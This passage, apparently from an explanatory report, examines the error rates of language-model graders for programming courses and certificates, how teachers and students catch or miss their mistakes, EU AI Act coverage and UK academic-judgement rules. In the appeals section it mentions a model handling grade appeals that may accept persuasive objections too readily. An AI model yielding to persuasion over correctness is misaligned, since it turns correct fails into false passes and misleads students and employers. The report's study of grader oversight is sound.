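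If the experts find one broken program, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and if they find three, it rises to about 2.6%. At ten minutes per program, 300 checks take 50 hours, which is little work for a large platform. Coursera's model graded a thousand times as many submissions in its beta test.

The sample has to come from all the passes, because a sample of complaints would contain few false passes. The experts should not see the model's verdict or comments, which could influence them. They also have to be good at finding faults. If they notice only half of the broken programs, finding none in a sample of 300 shows only that fewer than about 2% of passes are broken.

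A low overall error rate can hide one bad assignment. If a platform has 50 equally popular assignments, and 40% of the passes are broken on one and none on the others, the overall rate is 0.8%. A sample of 300 passes would contain two or three broken programs on average, which looks acceptable unless someone notices that they all came from the same assignment. The worry is realistic because a single exercise at Auckland accounted for most of the faulty programs that passed the instructor's tests. Assignments that count most towards a certificate should have their own samples.

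Even if few of the programs that passed are broken, the grader may not be good at catching broken code, because learners may have submitted few broken programs. To measure the false acceptance rate, the platform needs a sample of all submissions, including those the grader failed.

The error rate for certificates can be higher than the error rate for individual projects. If 1% of passed projects are broken and a certificate requires five, up to 5% of certificates could include at least one broken project.

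An audit also stops being valid when the platform changes its model, prompt or rubric. The platform then has a new grader and should check a new sample, because changing a single instruction ruined some models' grading at KAUST.

### What platforms should publish

An employer needs only a few facts to judge a model-graded certificate:

- whether a person, a test suite or a model made the final decision, and whether anything ran the code
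- the false acceptance and false rejection rates for each type of assignment, with the number of programs checked and the method of checking
- the model version and the date of the last audit
- the limit on attempts, and how many attempts certificate holders typically needed

Publishing the error rates seems to carry little risk of helping people cheat, because the rates do not reveal the prompt or the hidden tests. The bigger obstacle is commercial, because a platform that admits to a 5% false acceptance rate may look worse than a competitor that has never measured its own.

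Platforms could also let certificate holders share their projects and test results with employers. An employer could then run the code or ask the applicant to explain it, and would depend less on the grade.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will regulate many model graders as "high-risk" systems, but the main duties do not apply yet. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that "evaluate learning outcomes" (quoted by Limante, 2026, in *AI in Education*) and systems that evaluate job candidates.

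The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* places AI systems that grade assignments counting towards a final evaluation under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, even if they only propose the grade. Keeping a human in charge therefore does not avoid the rules. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, in *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, draws the same conclusion from the Commission's draft guidelines. A tool that checks an exam paper for ambiguous wording or only averages existing grades can be exempt.

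It is less clear whether the rules cover private online certificates. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) include, as an example of a system outside the rules, a language-learning app that people choose to use and that does not lead to a credential or certification. This suggests that an app that does award a certificate could be covered, but it doesn't settle the question. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

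Hiring tests are a clearer case. The European Commission's *Employment* describes a system that scores applicants' answers in an online assessment and ranks the applicants to decide who gets an interview. It classifies this system as high-risk and says none of the exceptions apply. A model that grades a coding test for the same purpose would be hard to distinguish from that system. A system that only gives employees feedback on voluntary training is outside the rules.

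The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date for education and hiring systems to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date.

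The legal briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that since August 2026 companies have had to meet transparency requirements, such as informing users and marking AI-generated content. Providers and users of AI systems must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the Omnibus softened this duty. Neither rule requires a certificate to state how often its grader is wrong.

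Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act also requires organisations to tell people when they use such a system to help make decisions about them. A university that buys a grader should therefore receive accuracy figures, and its students should learn that a model helped to grade them. But an employer who reads the resulting certificate has no right to either piece of information.

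Even these duties may not apply to older systems. The European Union applies them to systems already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Platforms are likely to replace a grader's underlying model often, and it is unclear whether that would count as a significant change.

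## What can teaching staff catch, and which errors stay hidden?

Teaching staff can correct a model grader's mistakes only in work they check, and even then they often do so only partly. In an experiment with 1,339 schoolteachers, those who saw a wrong suggested mark removed about half of the error or less, on average. Students catch some mistakes that staff miss, but they have a reason to report only the ones that lowered their marks. Broken code that passes therefore tends to stay hidden unless someone looks for it.

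### Markers who see a suggested score

Many grading systems show staff the model's score and ask them to accept or change it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested how well teachers in Greece do this. Each teacher saw a student's five answers to an exercise and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers randomly attributed to a colleague or an AI system. The mark was always wrong, because the work deserved either 8 or 2. The teachers also had a list showing which answers were right, so they could find the fair mark by counting.

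The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' own marks were from the fair mark. A teacher who accepted the suggestion unchanged would be 3 points off.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Attributed to a colleague | Attributed to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too generous (fair mark 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. The remaining error was 0.3 points (22%) larger, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too generous, this belief made no clear difference. Jim Dickinson's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (Wonkhe, 2026) concludes that deference to AI works against students.

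That is a fair reading of the label's effect, but the largest remaining errors were the generous ones, whoever had supposedly made them. Such errors can pass work that should fail. The experiment can't show that the suggestion caused all of these errors, because no group marked the work without one. A fair mark of 2 also leaves more room to err upwards than a fair mark of 8, and some teachers may be reluctant to give a 2. Several wrote that they take illness or learning difficulties into account.

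The label had no clear effect on teachers of science, technology and mathematics, the group closest to programming instructors, although the differences between groups are uncertain. More importantly, someone marking code rarely has a list of which parts are right. The nearest equivalent is a set of test results. Without test results, the marker has to find the fault before correcting the score, which seems much harder than counting ticks. Goulas and colleagues note that in real marking, ambiguity and fatigue might make people rely more on the AI or prompt them to think for themselves.

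In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers who classified exam questions followed an AI's suggestions and became more accurate, but that AI was right 95% of the time. If teaching staff followed a grader that passes 40% of broken programs in the same way, they would miss many of those programs.

One remedy is for the marker to decide on a score before seeing the model's. Dickinson quotes a working paper from Ofqual, which regulates school and vocational qualifications in England, as saying that marking in parallel "avoids anchoring", the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. But parallel marking saves no marking time. The working paper, *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), acknowledges that it is hard to add human review without losing the efficiency that made AI attractive.

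The notebook grader at Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar used GPT-4.1 to grade one homework for the whole class for $2.41, while an instructor estimated that marking it by hand would take about 10 hours. Staff spent another 15 to 30 minutes per assignment reviewing the rubric. Hajizada and colleagues did not measure how long staff spent reviewing the scores, so the time saved is unknown. If staff reviewed each notebook as carefully as they would have marked it, the grader probably saved little time.

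Their system also labels each score with the model's confidence, so staff can check the doubtful ones first. This helps with difficult cases, but a broken program that the model passes with high confidence would be at the end of the queue. Williamson also warns that such confidence measures don't necessarily match accuracy.

Telling markers that the model makes mistakes takes almost no effort and may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who received a warning said they had noticed errors in an AI's results, compared with 82% of those who did not. The task was not grading, and people who expect errors may also be more likely to say they saw some.

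### AI teaching assistants that answer students directly

When a model answers a student directly, staff usually don't see the answer first, so the student has to decide whether to believe it.

Experienced teachers tend to rate language-model feedback on student code highly. In *Partnering with AI* (2025), teachers judged 55 of 60 model responses correct and the other 5 partly correct. One teacher said that finding a small error might have taken five minutes, and that the AI would probably be far better at it.

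Students are less able to tell good feedback from bad. *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025) describes a small test in which students read GPT-4 Turbo's comments on four faulty programs and judged whether the errors it described were real:

| Program | Was the feedback correct? | Students who believed it |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, program A | Yes | 11 of 11 |
| Problem 1, program B | No | 3 of 9 |
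| Problem 2, program A | Yes | 5 of 10 |
| Problem 2, program B | No | 6 of 10 |

On the second problem, more students believed the wrong feedback than the correct feedback. Those who believed wrong feedback also rated it useful, at 4.0 and 3.7 out of 5. Many students who judged the feedback correctly had run the code and checked what the feedback described. Others trusted a comment because it seemed "perfect", or distrusted one because it was confusing or contained no code.

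With about ten students per program, these numbers are only a rough guide. The test also covered only feedback that claimed to find a fault. A teaching assistant can make the opposite mistake and tell a student that a broken program is fine, which leaves the student little reason to run it again. On five programming problems in the same study, GPT-4 Turbo classified between 0% and 30% of the failing programs as correct, depending on the problem.

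Newer models make fewer mistakes on short exercises, so students should now see wrong feedback less often. They may not get better at noticing it, though, because checking an assistant's answers will seem like a waste of effort if they are nearly always right.

Feedback is easier to check when it includes a test case that the student's program fails, but only if the test is valid. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) analysed 6,693 submissions from 215 students. Plain-language hints were helpful 92.5% of the time, but only 66% of the AI-written test cases were valid. Students who received hints finished more exercises and reached a correct solution sooner. Even valid test cases did not reduce the number of further attempts, perhaps because beginners can't yet trace a failing input back to the fault. Software can remove most invalid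 tests by running them on a reference solution before a student sees them.

### Who complains about a wrong grade

Appeals mainly correct false rejections, because a student whose working program is marked as failing has lost marks and can often show that the program works. When a broken program passes, the student may not know about the fault and would lose marks by reporting it.

*Integrating LLMs for Grading and Appeal Resolution in Computer Science Education* (Aytutuldu, Yol and Akgul, 2025) describes a second-year programming course at Gebze Technical University in Turkey that used a language model to grade quizzes and exams. Students appealed 185 of about 850 grades, and 137 of the appeals (74%) led to a change. The average appealed grade rose from 21.6 to 34.4 out of 100.

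A language model also handled the appeals, so the grade increases are weaker evidence than they seem that the grader was too harsh. The model received the question, the rubric, the student's answer, the first evaluation and the student's objection. The researchers do not report whether anyone independently checked the new grades, so some increases may reflect persuasive objections rather than correct answers. A model that accepts objections too readily would turn correct fails into false passes. The grades that nobody appealed remain largely unchecked, since human markers independently graded only one question on 30 final exams.

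Complaint counts can greatly understate a grader's errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, a grader with GPT-4o's error rates passed 111 broken ones. It would also fail 107 working ones, for a total of 218 errors, or 22% of grades. If half of the wrongly failed students complain and staff correct all their grades, staff will have recorded only about 54 errors, or 5% of grades, and all 111 false passes will remain.

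A lack of complaints is equally weak evidence. Hajizada and colleagues received no regrade requests from their 24 students, which suggests that few felt unfairly marked down but gives almost no information about marks that were too high.

Students seem willing to challenge a machine. In EdSurge's *I built an AI grading tool*, a teacher describes students who objected when the tool deducted points for work it had missed, usually because a screenshot had cut off part of the page. The teacher restored the points and found that students challenged the AI much sooner than they would challenge a person. This makes appeals a better safeguard against harsh grades than before, but it doesn't help catch generous ones.

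Generous errors may also fall mostly on weak work. Times Higher Education reports that in the comparison of ChatGPT with human markers on bioscience essays, ChatGPT tended to give lower-scoring essays higher marks than people did, and higher-scoring essays lower marks. If code graders behave similarly, inflated marks will go mostly to the students who most need to hear that something is wrong with their code.

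Even honest students who want to know whether their answers are right often miss a false pass. Li, Hsu and colleagues studied this in an introductory Python course at the University of Illinois in late 2021 (*Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*). Students explained in plain English what a piece of code does, and an automatic grader marked each explanation right or wrong. The grader used an older technique than today's language models and was about 87% accurate, similar to the course's teaching assistants. To produce more errors, the researchers secretly made the grader pass every answer to two questions and fail every answer to two others.

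In interviews, students recognised 32% of the false passes and 78% of the false fails. In an online survey, where they had to click a button to report a mistake, they reported 4% of the false passes and 53% of the false fails. The 4% probably understates how many they noticed, because nearly half of the survey participants later said they had not reported every error they saw. After excluding those participants, the researchers estimated that students recognised about 20% of the false passes.

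Staff therefore have to look for false passes themselves. The most reliable way is a random audit of passed programs, like the one described above for certificates. Staff can also turn every fault that anyone finds into a new test, which takes less work. If a teaching assistant discovers that one student's quiz function fails on tied marks, the course can add a list with tied marks to its tests and rerun every program that passed. This takes a few minutes and finds everyone who made the same mistake.

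### What a false pass does to a learner

Li and colleagues also measured whether the grader's errors affected learning. After the practice questions, students answered slightly altered versions, for example with `<` changed to `>`. The table shows the estimated chance that a student answered the altered question correctly.

| Practice answer and verdict | Interviews | Online survey |
|---|---|---|
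| Wrong answer, grader failed it | 40% | 37% |
| Wrong answer, grader passed it | 29% | 16% |
| Right answer, grader passed it | 67% | 67% |
| Right answer, grader failed it | 62% | 36% |

A false pass lowered a student's chance of getting the next question right by 11 percentage points in the interviews and 21 in the survey. After a false pass, students gave 91 wrong answers to the altered questions. In 55 of these, they repeated the original mistake or made more mistakes than before.

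Every student saw model answers alongside the grader's verdict, so a careful reader could have spotted a false pass. But students spent less time on the feedback when the grader had passed them, and some who read it decided their answer was close enough. If anything, false passes harmed stronger students more. In the survey, a false pass cut their estimated chance of a correct later answer from 45% to 19%, compared with 24% to 11% for weaker students. The researchers suggest that stronger students were more confident in their wrong answers.

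False fails did even more damage in the survey, where the chance of a correct later answer fell from 67% to 36%. The damage was different, though, because 22 of 23 wrong answers that followed a false fail still showed a correct understanding of the code. These students had mostly reworded their explanations and made them too vague. In the interviews, where students had to talk through their reasoning, false fails had no clear effect on learning.

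It is unclear how far this applies to programs. A student can run a program and may discover the fault later, which is harder with a written explanation. But the grader in this experiment gave only a verdict and standard model answers, while a language model can also write a paragraph explaining why a broken program is correct, which might make the mistake more convincing. There is no direct evidence here for either possibility.

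Because the altered questions came in the same session as the practice ones, the effect on later courses is also an inference, though a plausible one. The student who wrote the quiz function thinks that filtering out a value removes one item. In a database course, the same idea could lead the student to delete every order with a matching price when only one should go. A teacher there might not realise that the mistake began with a passing grade a year earlier. But later exercises also give the student more chances to discover the misunderstanding, and no experiment described here followed students long enough to show whether they more often keep it or correct it.

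Imperfect automatic feedback can still be better than none. *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) describes an earlier study in which students who used an automatic grader wrote proofs that scored 11% better than those of students who didn't. That grader was about as accurate as human markers and gave feedback that teachers had written in advance, so the result is only weak evidence that a grader that often passes wrong answers would help students.

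### The UK debate about academic judgement

In autumn 2026, UK universities were also debating what they might lose if AI helps to mark. Students in England and Wales can take an unresolved complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education (OIA). By law, the OIA cannot consider any part of a complaint that concerns "matters of academic judgment", such as whether an essay deserved a higher mark.

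Dickinson argues in Wonkhe that AI marking could weaken the protection that stops students disputing an expert's opinion of their work. In his view, this protection depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed an opinion, and a student can dispute whether that happened. Asking a lecturer to approve the model's mark may not solve the problem, because someone who only glances at a number has arguably not exercised judgement.

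The OIA's guidance, *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)*, supports part of this argument. Under this guidance, academic judgement concerns matters on which an academic expert's opinion is essential, and is "not any judgment made by an academic". The fairness of procedures, the facts of a complaint and evidence of bias fall outside it. The OIA could therefore examine whether a university followed its own marking rules and whether a person reviewed the mark.

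But the guidance defines academic judgement by the kind of question, and lists marks among the things that normally involve it. It doesn't say that a mark loses its protection if a model suggested it. A university could argue that the value of an essay remains an academic question whatever software the marker used. Dickinson's argument would be stronger under the OIA's draft rules, which he says describe academic judgement as a decision that only someone with the right expertise can make.

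The closest case he cites comes from the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), in which an MBA student complained that AI had written some of the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied this, and the OIA found it reasonable to trust the marker's account over an AI detection tool. Two people had marked the dissertation, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment. The case shows the value of a marker who can explain how they reached a mark, but it doesn't settle what happens when a marker did use AI.

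Anyone can check whether a program returns 6.75 for a given list, but the marks it should earn for design are a matter of judgement. A student with a working program might therefore have a stronger complaint about a failed correctness criterion than about a low style mark. The OIA's guidance does not cover this distinction. No change to the rules would uncover false passes, because nobody complains about them.

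A month later, Copeland (2026), a quality assurance manager at a London business school, gave a different reason for caution in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*. Copeland accepts that the workload is heavy. Reading 50 essays of 1,500 words and writing 200 words on each means processing 85,000 words for one assignment. But Copeland argues that if a lecturer barely looks at the AI's feedback, students lose the expertise they came for and may trust their grades less.

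Supporters of supervised marking answer that AI need not replace the lecturer. The University of Exeter's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence in Marking and Feedback* says that open and responsible use can make feedback better and faster, as long as it supports academic judgement. *Assessment marking using AI with confidence*, from the vocational awarding body City & Guilds, requires assessors to review every submission in full and holds them accountable for the marks. This is stricter than quickly approving the AI's marks, but it removes much of the time saving.

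Ofqual does not allow AI to be the only marker for the qualifications it regulates, which do not include degrees. Williamson finds it more promising to have people mark first and use AI to check their work. For code, the model could flag programs that it would fail but a human marker passed, and the marker could then run them. This would cost more than human marking alone, but it could catch false passes that people miss, and markers would grade each program before seeing the model's score. It would also preserve markers' expertise, which Williamson warns could decline if they mark less.

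### Asking the student

Staff can also watch students work or ask them about their programs. *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* (Kästner, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University course, usually of 100 to 170 students, on building software around machine-learning models. Students may use AI for everything except exams. Kästner no longer relies on work done at home to test understanding.

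After every assignment, each student has a 15-minute conversation with a teaching assistant, who asks about the work and follows up on the answers. The conversation is pass/fail and counts for 20% of the assignment's points. Students who fail can try again without a penalty, and quite a few fail the first time. A strict assistant therefore takes up more of a student's time but doesn't lower their marks, which reduces the unfairness of assistants having different standards.

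Resubmitting the written work carries a 10% penalty. Kästner introduced it because some students submitted AI-generated solutions without thinking and then looked only at the problems grading found. A course with an automatic grader would be even more vulnerable to this, since each round of grading takes seconds and carries no penalty.

Kästner's course focuses more on engineering decisions than on writing code, but a programming course could adapt the format. A teaching assistant could ask the student who submitted the quiz function what it returns for 0, 0 and 8. The student might say 4, run it and see 8. The assistant could then ask the student to fix the function, or to make it drop the two lowest marks instead of one. A student who understands the program should manage such a change in a few minutes, while one who copied it may not know where to start.

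But a conversation won't necessarily reveal broken code. If neither person thinks of tied marks, the student can explain the function fluently and pass. The assistant should therefore arrive with test results and a few difficult inputs. Kästner reports no measurements of how well the conversations work, but he mentions that a Stanford course is apparently testing a similar approach in a controlled experiment.

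One round of conversations takes an estimated 25 hours for 100 students and 42.5 hours for 170, before any retries. Kästner staffs the course with one assistant for every 20 students, so each assistant would spend about five hours on conversations after each assignment. If a quarter of students need a second attempt, that rises to just over six hours. A single round for 1,000 students would take 250 hours.

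These conversations take more staff time than automatic grading, but not more than careful marking by hand. The Qatar instructor estimated 10 hours for 23 notebooks, or about 26 minutes each, which is longer than one of Kästner's conversations. Staff on a large course could also talk to a random tenth of the students after each assignment. With 1,000 students, that would take 25 hours per assignment, and nobody would know in advance who would be chosen.
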